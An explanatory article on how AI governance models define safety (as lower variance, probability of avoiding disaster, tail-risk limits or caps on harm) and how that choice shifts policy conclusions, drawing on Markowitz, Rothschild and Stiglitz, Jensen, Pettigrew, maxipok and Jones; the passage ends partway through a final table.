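# How the mathematical definition of safety changes conclusions in AI governance models

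## How governance models represent safety

A formal model of AI governance describes mathematically, in simplified form, how AI developers respond to rules and incentives. In the usual version, a developer chooses how much to spend on making its AI capable and how much on making it safe. Those choices produce a distribution of outcomes, which gives the probability of each thing that might happen. A regulator acting for the public sets taxes, limits or payments, knowing that the developer will respond in its own interest. Economists use such models to ask whether a government should subsidise safety research, raise the price of computing power, limit the number of competitors or order a pause.

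Governance modellers have to express safety as a number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) notes that economists sometimes treat risk as variability, while safety engineers combine the probability of a harmful event with its consequences. Modellers can follow either approach, and they have at least four definitions of safety to choose from: lower variance of outcomes, a higher chance that no disaster happens, a limit on the worst few outcomes, and a cap on how much harm a disaster can do. The choice of definition can change whether a policy looks good or bad.

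### The basic tools

Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 units of something the public values and a 10 percent chance of losing 10. Its mean, the average weighted by probability, is 8. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 36. A quantile is a cut-off point in the list of outcomes ranked from worst to best. The 5 percent quantile here is a loss of 10, because that loss fills the bottom 10 percent of the list. Measures of tail risk use only the worst outcomes. Value at risk is the smallest loss that outcomes exceed with no more than a stated probability, such as 1 percent, and conditional value at risk is the average loss across the worst 1 percent of outcomes. For this project, both equal 10.

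People do not always choose the option with the highest mean. Economists model this with expected utility, in which they give each outcome a score, called its utility, and average the scores instead of the outcomes. If each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, the chooser is risk-averse. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research group Forethought, gives the example of an AI that would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average. A utility equal to the square root of the money produces this choice, since the certain $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble has an average utility of 5. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Rethink Priorities, describes risk aversion more loosely, as a dislike of bets with high variance. The two descriptions often agree, but variance counts an unexpected gain as heavily as an unexpected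 loss of the same size, and the usual utility functions do not.

Other models track risk over time using a hazard rate, the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the later months matter only if no catastrophe happened in the earlier ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives the probability of survival in the same way, but models safety as a threshold that rises at a steady pace. The hazard is zero while the most capable AI is at or below the threshold, but becomes positive once capability passes it and tends to grow with the gap.

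With several developers, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Mckay Jensen, who wrote a series of blog posts on modelling AI governance, gives an example in *Safety and performance with competing managers*. Two developers can each take an action that triples their own payoff but adds an independent one in two chance that everyone gets nothing. If both hold back, each receives 1. If one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and its cautious rival 0.5. If both do, each can expect 0.75. The risky action has the higher expected payoff whatever the rival does (1.5 against 1, or 0.75 against 0.5), so in equilibrium both take it, and both are worse off than if they had held back. Neither is cautious enough because each developer's caution benefits the other as much as itself.

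### Jensen's model

*An economic model for AI governance*, the first paper in the series, uses a more general set-up. A developer, whom Jensen calls the manager, wants an AI to produce some good, *x*, but can only give the AI a proxy objective, *x̂*. An alignment distribution, *ξ*, gives the probability of each value of *x* for any given *x̂*. With perfect alignment, the result is what the developer asked for. Otherwise *x* is uncertain, either because the developer does not fully understand the system or because it cannot specify exactly what it wants.

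The developer receives a benefit *ρ(x)* from the result and pays a cost *c(x̂)* to train and host the AI. It picks the instruction that maximises

E[*ρ(x)* | *x̂*] − *c(x̂)*,

where E stands for the mean. The public, meanwhile, gets utility *u(x)* and can pay the developer a transfer *t(x)* that depends on the result. In the cases that interest Jensen most, this transfer is the developer's whole reward. The public then looks for the payment schedule that maximises E[*u(x)* − *t(x)* | *x̂*], subject to one condition: the developer will choose whichever *x̂* maximises E[*t(x)* | *x̂*] − *c(x̂)*. That condition does most of the work. The regulator never gets to choose *x̂*. It chooses payments, or penalties, and has to live with the developer's best reply.

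In one example from *Modeling some failure modes of AI*, workers gain from automation up to a point and lose from it afterwards, while their employer's costs are lowest at a different level of automation. The workers, or someone acting for them, may then pay the employer to move closer to the level they prefer. Jensen also adds an AI that automates more than the employer asked for by an unknown amount *δ*, so that *x* = *x̂* + *δ*, where *x* is the actual level of automation and *x̂* is the level the employer requested. The employer's interests differ from the workers', and the AI's behaviour differs from the employer's instructions, so a regulator who fixed only one of these problems would still face the other.

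Jensen introduces safety by replacing the single instruction with two kinds of effort, performance *p* and safety *s*. The outcome should tend to be higher when *p* is higher and have lower variance when *s* is higher. Safety at this stage means predictability, so a risk-averse developer has a reason to put effort into it.

In the worked example that follows, the outcome is instead +*p* with probability *s*/(1+*s*), and −*p* otherwise. Here *s* is the odds of success, so *s* = 1 means an even chance and *s* = 9 means a 90% chance. Jensen uses odds because effort can be any positive number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. More safety raises the chance of the good outcome, and higher performance increases both the good the system does when it works and the damage it does when it fails.

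Jensen first asked whether safety lowers variance, and this kind does so only sometimes. In the two-outcome example, the variance is 4*p*²*s*/(1+*s*)², which rises as *s* goes from 0 to 1 and falls after that. A developer with a 10 percent chance of success has a variance of 0.36*p*². If it adds enough safety to reach an even chance, the variance nearly triples, to *p*², even though the risk of disaster drops from 90 percent to 50 percent. The variance starts low because a project that will almost certainly fail is predictable. Above even odds, more safety reduces both the risk of disaster and the variance, provided that performance stays fixed. Even then, safety effort also raises the mean, so the example never isolates the effect of lower variance. A mean-preserving contraction does, because it makes outcomes less spread out without changing their average.

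The example also gives the regulator a role. Jensen considers a public that is more risk-averse than the developer. A standard utility function, −e^(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more risk aversion, makes their disagreement easy to measure. Leaving costs aside, the performance that maximises expected utility is ln(*s*)/(2*a*) whenever the odds are better than even. At *s* = 9, a developer with *a* = 1 wants performance of about 1.1 and a public with *a* = 2 wants half of that, so they disagree about how large a disaster to risk even though they agree on its probability.

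### Four definitions side by side

Because it has only two outcomes, Jensen's example can hold all four definitions at once.

| Definition of safety | What the modeller measures | Value in the example | What improves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower variance | Spread of outcomes around the mean | 4*p*²*s*/(1+*s*)² | Lower *p*; higher *s* once *s* is above 1 |
| Higher success probability | Chance that no disaster happens | *s*/(1+*s*) | Higher *s* only |
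| Limit on tail risk | Average loss in the worst 1 percent of outcomes | *p* until *s* reaches 99, then less | Lower *p* while *s* is below 199; higher *s* once it is above 99 |
| Cap on the size of harm | Largest possible loss | *p* | Lower *p* only |

At *s* = 99, the chance of disaster is exactly 1 percent. Below 99, disasters make up all of the worst 1 percent of outcomes, so extra safety effort does not change the average loss used in the tail risk row. At *s* = 199, the worst 1 percent is half disasters and half successes, and its average is zero. Above 199, the average is a gain, and cutting performance reduces it.

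These entries also depend on the rest of the model. In Jensen's model of competing developers, each developer's disaster cost is a fixed *d* instead of *p*, and performance determines only who wins the prize. A limit on performance therefore cannot make disasters smaller, as it does in the one-developer example. Jensen then compares taxes and subsidies, in *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, by the probability of a safe outcome, which is a natural measure when severity is constant.

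The well-known race model that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016 also measures safety as a probability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each competitor in that model chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the winner's level is the chance of avoiding disaster. Every competitor gets zero if disaster occurs, so the model does not distinguish smaller disasters from larger ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does represent severity, using *D* for the monetary value of the harm. But the winner and loser both suffer *D*, so it cancels out of the conditions that determine when they deploy. Halving *D* would therefore halve the damage to the public without changing the speed of the race.

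*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) measures AI risk by the variance of a misalignment term, *φ*. In its model, *φ* averages zero and the long-run harm to each person grows with *φ*², so the variance of *φ* tracks the average harm, not how widely harms are spread around that average. The measure therefore differs from the one in the first row of the table, although the two look alike.

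### Input, objective and constraint

Safety can also play different roles within one model, and switching between these roles causes much confusion. It may be an input, something the developer puts resources into. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Gan's model divides computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, with 50 percent going to capability and 5 percent to safety at full speed.

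Safety as an objective means avoiding catastrophe, which is what the public wants, whereas the share of computing power devoted to safety is only an input. In Gan's model, this computing power produces safety knowledge, knowledge lowers the hazard rate, and the hazard accumulates into a probability of catastrophe. The first step has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share makes learning only one and a half times as fast. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 percent. Requiring every competing developer to raise its safety share fivefold, to 25 percent of its computing power, lowers that probability only to 53.6 percent.

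Safety's third role is as a constraint that the regulator imposes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a technology by two numbers, performance and safety, and lets the regulator set a minimum for safety. The single safety number covers harms ranging from physical injury to damage to political institutions. The minimum can apply to the company that builds a general-purpose model, to the specialist that adapts it for a particular use, or to both. A weak minimum on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule, because the general-purpose developer knows the specialist must comply and so spends less on safety itself.

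Regulation can constrain outcomes directly instead of constraining effort. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and regulators compare these estimates with thresholds set in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer staged approval, in which the regulator either allows release or first requires a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator decides whether to permit wider release or withdraw the system. In their model, taxes do not achieve the best result because developers may be more optimistic about the harms than society is, and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs.

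### Testing a recommendation

A modeller can test how much a policy conclusion depends on the definition of safety by changing the definition while keeping the developer's options, costs and beliefs the same. The recommendation is robust if it points the same way under every definition that fits the case, and an artifact of the modeller's choice if it reverses or disappears. Not every definition fits every case. One that caps the size of harm, for example, is of little use where nobody can make the disaster smaller.

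In Jensen's example, performance is 10 and the chance of success is 90 percent before a subsidy for safety research. Suppose the subsidy raises the chance of success to 95 percent, and the developer responds to the lower risk of failure by raising performance to 15. Safety improves if it is defined as the probability of success. It worsens under the other three definitions, because the variance rises from 36 to about 43, and both the largest possible loss and the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases rise from 10 to 15. If performance rose only to 12, the variance would fall to about 27, and safety would improve under two definitions and worsen under two. The subsidy increases the variance only if performance rises above about 13.8. The mean outcome improves in both cases, so a public that cared only about averages would be content with either.

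Testing how the definition of safety affects a model's conclusions is hard because every other assumption must stay the same. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also studies minimum safety rules in a chain that runs from a general-purpose developer to the firms that use its model, but finds that the rules do not backfire. It defines safety differently, with training data reducing the probability of accidents. However, Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to other assumptions: the cost of safety takes a different form, several firms compete downstream, and the model specifies how they bargain over fees. Because the two models differ in so many ways, we cannot tell from their results how much the definition contributed.

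*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps safety as odds and changes only whether every developer or just the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Its first two claims about compute prices hold under both assumptions, but the later ones depend on which is used.

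## Safety as lower variance

Economists took the habit of treating risk as variance from finance. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, began with the rule that an investor should pick whatever has the highest expected return, and rejected it because it never prefers a mixed portfolio to the best single security, although sensible investors do diversify. Markowitz's replacement counts expected return as good and variance as bad. If outcome *x*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ and the mean is *E*, the variance is

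*V* = Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *E*)².

In mean-variance portfolio theory, an investor rules out any portfolio if another has a higher mean return without more variance, or less variance without a lower mean return. The investor chooses among the rest according to their tolerance for risk. If a governance model defines safety as lower variance, a policy improves safety when it lowers the variance of outcomes, *V*. A stricter definition also requires the expected outcome, *E*, to stay the same.

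Holding more securities does not always lower a portfolio's variance much, because their returns tend to move together. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway companies is less diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, mines, utilities and factories. A society that relies on many AI developers using similar methods has a similar problem, since one flaw could affect all their systems at once.

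### Mean-preserving contractions

Markowitz offered variance as a working rule. The question of what "riskier" ought to mean came later, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared four answers. Suppose that *X* and *Y* are two uncertain outcomes with the same mean. *Y* might be riskier because:

1. it has the same distribution as *X* plus random noise, where the noise averages zero whatever the value of *X*;
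2. every risk-averse person prefers *X*;
3. it results from moving probability out of the middle of *X*'s distribution and into both tails, perhaps in several steps, without changing the mean;
4. it has the higher variance.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that the first three are equivalent and that the fourth is different. A change from *X* to *Y* in any of the first three senses is a mean-preserving spread, and the reverse is a mean-preserving contraction. So if a safety measure is a mean-preserving contraction, every risk-averse person favours it or is indifferent to it, whatever the shape of their utility function.

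The proof also gives a test for whether *Y* is riskier than *X*. For any target *y*, an outcome's shortfall is the amount by which it falls below *y*, or zero if it is above *y*. *Y* is riskier than *X* if its average shortfall is at least as large for every target. If every risk-averse person prefers *X*, then *X* passes this test, because someone who cares only about shortfalls below a given target is risk-averse. To prove the converse, Rothschild and Stiglitz built the noise step by step out of small spreads. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) found and fixed an error in that construction, and all the conclusions still hold.

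In many pairs of outcomes, neither passes the test against the other. Suppose one project has a 10 percent chance of losing 9 and otherwise gains 1, while another has a 90 percent chance of losing 2 and otherwise gains 18. Both have a mean of zero. The first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 36, so a mean-variance chooser takes the first. So does anyone who minimises the average shortfall below zero, which is 0.9 for the first project and 1.8 for the second. But a person with the utility function −e^(−*x*) finds the first project as bad as a certain loss of 6.7 and the second only as bad as a certain loss of 1.9. Both people are risk-averse and neither is making a mistake, but ranking the projects by variance still counts the first as safer.

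According to Rothschild and Stiglitz, ranking options by variance is guaranteed to agree with ranking them by expected utility only if utility is quadratic, as in *x* − *bx*². That function peaks and then falls, so beyond some point the chooser prefers less of a good thing to more. Few people would want to assume the public has such preferences when modeling a technology that might bring very large benefits.

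### The argument for paying developers to be safer

In Jensen's series, the public's greater risk aversion is one reason for a regulator to step in. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Safety effort narrows the range of outcomes and leaves the average alone.
2. The developer and the public both dislike risk, and the public dislikes it more.
3. The developer pays for safety effort and chooses the amount that suits itself.
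4. The developer therefore stops before the public would want it to.
5. The public should therefore pay for extra safety, or tax the lack of it.

In the most favourable setting this works exactly. Let outcomes follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with mean *m* and variance *v*/*s*, so that doubling safety effort *s* halves the variance. Each unit of effort costs *c*. For someone with the utility function −e^(−*ax*), the project is then worth the same as a certain payment of

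*m* − *av*/(2*s*) − *cs*,

which is highest at *s* = √(*av*/2*c*). If the developer has *a* = 1 and the public has *a* = 2, the public wants about 41 percent more safety effort than the developer provides. A subsidy that covers half the cost of safety closes the gap. So does a tax of half a unit for each unit of variance, although a regulator would find that harder to run, because it sees one outcome and not the spread of outcomes that might have happened.

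In this example, the gap disappears if the developer and the public are equally risk-averse. But a gap can also arise because the developer bears only part of the outcome. Suppose the developer is as risk-averse as the public but receives only half of every gain and bears only half of every loss. The variance of its own payoff is then a quarter of the total variance, and it chooses half as much safety as it would if it bore the whole outcome. A regulator may do better to rely on this premise, since it is usually easier to show that a company does not bear all the harm it could cause than to show that it is less risk-averse than the public.

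The first premise fails in Jensen's two-outcome example because more safety also raises the mean. Even a public with no risk aversion would pay something for safety in it, so the example supports a subsidy without relying on variance.

Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because it also depends on which outcomes the safety effort narrows. For example, suppose a project has a mean of zero and a variance of 1.5, and two safety measures each cut the variance to 1 without changing the mean. One narrows the bad half of the outcomes and the other narrows the good half. The table gives the largest fixed amount each side would pay for each measure, whatever the outcome.

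| Project before the measure | Effect of the measure | Developer (*a* = 1) would pay | Public (*a* = 2) would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of gaining 1; otherwise −2 or 0, equally likely | −2 or 0 becomes −1 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Even chance of losing 1; otherwise 0 or 2, equally likely | 0 or 2 becomes 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the more risk-averse party would pay less for the measure. It must pay even when the project goes badly, when it can least afford to, and the measure does not help in that case. Without regulation, a developer might therefore buy more of this kind of safety than the public wants. Variance before and after the measure is the same in both rows, so a regulator who measured only variance could not tell the two measures apart.

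The case for a subsidy therefore depends on safety effort making outcomes more predictable where they are bad, and on the developer caring less about those outcomes than the public does. It also depends on performance staying fixed, because a developer that pushes performance further in response can raise the variance again.

### Hard cases

If safety means lower variance, a system that is certain to cause a disaster counts as maximally safe, because its variance is zero. In Jensen's two-outcome example, where a project either gains or loses *p*, swapping the chances of success and failure leaves the variance unchanged. Projects with a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of success both have a variance of 0.36*p*², although the first loses 0.8*p* on average and the second gains 0.8*p*.

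Markowitz used the mean as well as the variance, and the mean separates these two projects, but adding it does not remove the problem. The earlier project, with a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 10, has a mean of 8 and a variance of 36. Under the usual score, *m* − *aV*/2, it scores −10 when *a* = 1, the same as a certain loss of 10. When *a* = 2 it scores −28, and the rule prefers the certain loss. Nobody who prefers more to less would make that choice, because the project never loses more than 10 and nine times out of ten it gains 10. The score is accurate for bell-shaped outcomes, but a disaster risk with only two outcomes is far from bell-shaped.

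Good surprises cause a similar problem. Suppose a system delivers 10 units of benefit for certain, and a design change adds a 1 percent chance that it delivers 1,000 instead, perhaps by finding a cure for a major disease. No outcome has become worse, and the mean has nearly doubled to 19.9. But the variance has risen from zero to about 9,700, so with *a* = 1 the score drops to around −4,800. A regulator who taxed variance would charge the developer heavily for this improvement.

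Markowitz saw part of this difficulty and thought the mean-variance rule suited investment better than speculation. Some people might accept fair bets that a mean-variance chooser always refuses because they also care about the average cubed deviation from the mean. This quantity is positive when the long tail is on the good side and negative when it is on the bad side. Many disputes in AI governance concern long tails of both kinds, so the field looks more like speculation than ordinary investment.

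### Risk aversion and extinction

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows that risk aversion can also lead to an alarming conclusion when it isn't defined by variance. The paper's target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. Each charity can change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other futures gain or lose probability in proportion.

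Pettigrew replaces expected utility with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. Each outcome's weight is *R*(chance of doing at least this well) minus *R*(chance of doing better), where *R* is a risk function that transforms probabilities. With *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, a person values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 35 units, which is cautious but not extreme. One unit of value in the table is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

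| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 in 10 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99 percent | about 98.5 percent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 percent | about 1.5 percent |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

Under expected utility theory, supporting the Happy Future Fund is by far the better choice, adding about a billion units of utility. Under the risk-weighted theory, the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, despite being a hundred times less likely. Supporting the Quiet End Foundation is then the better choice, because it makes extinction more likely and both of those futures less likely.

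A rule based on variance would also favour extinction in this example, unless it gave variance only a minute weight, but for a worse reason. About 99 percent of the variance comes from the long happy future, which is as far from the mean as the miserable one and a hundred times more likely. If the miserable future were impossible, Pettigrew's argument would fail, but extinction would still lower the variance.

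Pettigrew also argues that even a donor who does not mind risk should choose this way. The argument relies on an example of eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, since a person choosing for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so the donor should choose cautiously on their behalf. Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction, and takes no position on whether the fault lies in the theory of value, the moral theory or somewhere else.

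Pettigrew found that the result holds for any starting probability of extinction. But in the comments on *Longtermism, Risk and Extinction*, the version of the paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pettigrew agreed that the result is reasonably sensitive to the probability of the miserable future. With the risk function above, lowering that probability from one in 10 million to one in 30 million is enough to make the Happy Future Fund rank first again, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three.

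In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) first object to extending the argument from one cautious donor to everyone. They argue that a duty not to impose serious risks of harm on others without their consent would explain more naturally why many people think the climbing leader should turn back, though they do not claim that people have such a duty. The duty would also fit the common view that a doctor may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a parent can either have a child now, who will grow up cautious and whose life will be either very happy or very unhappy, or have a different child later, who will grow up loving risk and whose life will certainly be satisfactory. Whichever option the parent chooses, the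 resulting child's attitude to risk counts against it.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to require evaluating a gamble for each person by that person's own standards, then combining the results. But someone who exists in only some of the possible futures has no overall prospect to evaluate, so the method gives no answer for choices in which extinction is at stake.

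These objections do not address the individual risk-averse donor. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a more practical reply, that this donor can work against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, moving a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a good or middling one is better than moving it to extinction. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or powerful new weapons, would probably also make a miserable future more likely. This seems the strongest of the replies, though it depends on how much work against the causes of a miserable future can achieve. Pettigrew tried a version in which both charities also improve the odds of the better futures. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice, but with an exponent of 2, the Quiet End Foundation remains better even after the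 odds of a mediocre future over a miserable one have risen ninefold.

A more radical response is to reject the risk-weighted decision theory. One commenter on Pettigrew's forum post argued that ordinary cautious people would think it insane to end the world over a one in 10 million risk, so the theory does not describe their caution. Pettigrew replied that expected utility also has bizarre implications at this scale, such as ranking a one in 10¹⁴ improvement in humanity's long-run chances above saving a million lives now. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2020) defends the risk-weighted theory against Pettigrew's own earlier argument that only people who maximise expected utility are rational.

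### When variance works

Variance is a sound measure when all the possible distributions have the same shape and differ only in centre and spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz credit this restriction to the economist James Tobin and call it very severe. Under this restriction, if the mean is fixed, lower variance always means a contraction, which every risk-averse person prefers. Bell-shaped outcomes meet the condition, so variance may serve well for the ordinary errors of a deployed system, such as forecasts that are slightly too high about as often as they are slightly too low.

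Variance can also be useful as a proxy for another quantity, as it is for average harm in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues. In *Markowitz Revisited*, Markowitz (1976) gives a looser defence, that mean and variance can often approximate expected utility closely and take much less work to use. Analysts can check that approximation for shares against years of past returns, but there is no comparable record for disasters caused by advanced AI.

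Rough symmetry is a useful sign that variance is a reliable measure of risk, because it rules out one-sided tails, but it is not a guarantee. An even chance of gaining or losing 1 has a variance of 1. A gamble with a 0.4 percent chance of gaining 10, the same chance of losing 10, and otherwise no change is also symmetric and has the same mean, but its variance is only 0.8. Someone with the utility function −e^(−*x*) would nevertheless give up about 4.5 to avoid the second gamble and only about 0.4 to avoid the first.

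## Safety as the probability of avoiding disaster

A project that is certain to end in disaster is perfectly safe if safety means low variance in outcomes, but it has zero safety if safety means the probability of avoiding disaster. Governance models express this probability in three common forms.

The simplest is the success probability itself, a level between 0 and 1, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where more safety makes a developer slower. With Jensen's odds, each extra unit of safety buys less than the one before: going from *s* = 1 to *s* = 2 adds 17 percentage points to the success probability, *s*/(1+*s*), while going from 9 to 10 adds less than one. With a hazard rate *h*(*t*) that can change over time, the probability of reaching time *T* without a disaster is

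exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*),

or e^(−*hT*) if the hazard is constant. A hazard of 1 percent a year leaves a 90 percent chance of success after ten years but only 37 percent after a hundred. Any constant hazard, however small, makes disaster certain in the end, so a regulator who sets a monthly ceiling also has to ask how many months it will apply.

A 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster can be expressed as a level of 0.9, odds of 9 or a total hazard of about 0.105. The three forms always rank projects in the same order, but a 10 percent improvement in safety means something different in each. Raising the level by 10 percent cuts the risk of disaster from 10 percent to 1 percent. Raising the odds by 10 percent cuts it only to 9.2 percent, and lowering the hazard by 10 percent cuts it to 9.0 percent. Modellers who share this definition of safety but express it in different forms can therefore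 reach very different conclusions about what a subsidy would achieve.

Race and growth models mostly measure safety by the probability of success because this makes them easy to solve. If a disaster leaves everyone with nothing and success is worth *V*, the expected payoff is the probability of success times *V*. The modeller does not have to estimate the severity of an event that has never happened or how much the public dislikes risk. Between two fixed outcomes, everyone who prefers success to disaster wants the higher chance of success, whether they maximise expected utility or follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory. This agreement depends on there being only two outcomes and on the policy changing neither of them.

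### Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a decision rule, maxipok, that depends only on the probability of success. Under this rule, anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

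*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the rule by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do avoid it, with a subscript 0 for the world without the action and 1 for the world with it. The action changes expected value by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving future better. Maxipok includes only the first term.

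The paper's main example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasts. If the future without this government is worth 1, removing the extinction risk adds 0.01 and the loss of quality subtracts 0.05. Maxipok still favours the government, although on these numbers it would be worth having only if the extinction risk it removed were above 5 percent.

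Following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake if surviving futures hardly varied in quality. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* turns this into a premise called Dichotomy: the value of the future is almost certain to be near zero or near some high figure, and nothing we do can move it anywhere else.

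One reason to believe the premise is that any reasonably good civilisation might improve until it is close to the best possible. The paper gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, thought that people who want to do whatever is right would converge as they shared information. That may be true, but it doesn't apply to a dictator who lacks that desire.

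Another defence holds that value has a ceiling. A society of a hundred billion free and happy people might already be close to it, in which case most futures without a catastrophe would be about equally good. But badness seems to have no such limit, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. The values of futures would then spread over a long negative range instead of clustering at two points. The forum commenter doubted that very large numbers of people would live lives not worth living if they could end them, but made an exception for suffering created as a threat.

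The premise would also hold if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, because every future that missed it would be nearly worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on whether this is so, but argues that it would not establish Dichotomy. Different groups may divide up the resources of space, and if half of those resources go to the best use, the future has about half its possible value. The commenter replied that dividing resources among very many groups would support Dichotomy, because the groups' differences would average out and all surviving futures would be worth about the same. But the differences average out only if the groups' values vary independently. If the groups all inherited values from the same few early AI systems, changing those systems would shift the average.

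Other replies defend maxipok without the strict premise. One commenter said that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so we should judge it by whether it leads to better decisions than other rules of thumb. They also suggested a weaker premise, that most of the ways we could permanently lose the best futures would leave less than a tenth of those futures' value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Another commenter thought that the United States, China and Russia could agree more easily not to end the world than on which values should shape it.

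These are good reasons for a government to give survival a very high priority. They are weaker reasons for a modeller to make success probability the only objective, because people can set aside a rule of thumb when it gives a bad answer, but a model's objective applies in every case.

### How much risk to accept for growth

Economic models usually still measure safety as the probability of success, but they let the public trade it against other things. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster growth. Using AI for *T* years multiplies consumption per person by e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). Jones treats the growth and the risk as arriving all at once, so *T* measures how heavily society uses AI. A follower of maxipok would set *T* to zero, because any use lowers the chance of survival.

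Jones's planner maximises expected utility instead, with death worth zero and the utility of consuming *c* in a year given by

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*),

or *ū* + ln *c* when *γ* = 1. A higher *γ* means that extra consumption loses its value faster. The constant *ū* makes life better than death.

Another year of AI raises consumption by *g* but adds a probability *δ* of losing everything. The planner continues as long as *δ* times the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below *g*. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. If AI raises growth to 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk per year, the expected loss from another year starts at 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent. The planner stops when people are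 rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 years of consumption.

| *γ* | Consumption multiplies by | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2 percent |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the cost starts at 12 percent of consumption, and the planner never uses AI at any of these values of *γ*. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

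A richer version replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. Adopting AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability *δ*, or changes growth and mortality for good. The planner adopts it if *δ* is below a cutoff,

*δ** = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI if humanity survives).

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and again values a year of life at 6 years of consumption. When *γ* = 2, welfare is proportional to

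7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*),

where *m* is mortality and *g* is growth. This comes to 325 without AI and about 342 with 10 percent growth, so the cutoff is 4.9 percent. Here are the cutoffs for all of Jones's main cases:

| *γ* | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 percent | 57.2 percent | 93.4 percent | 95.1 percent |
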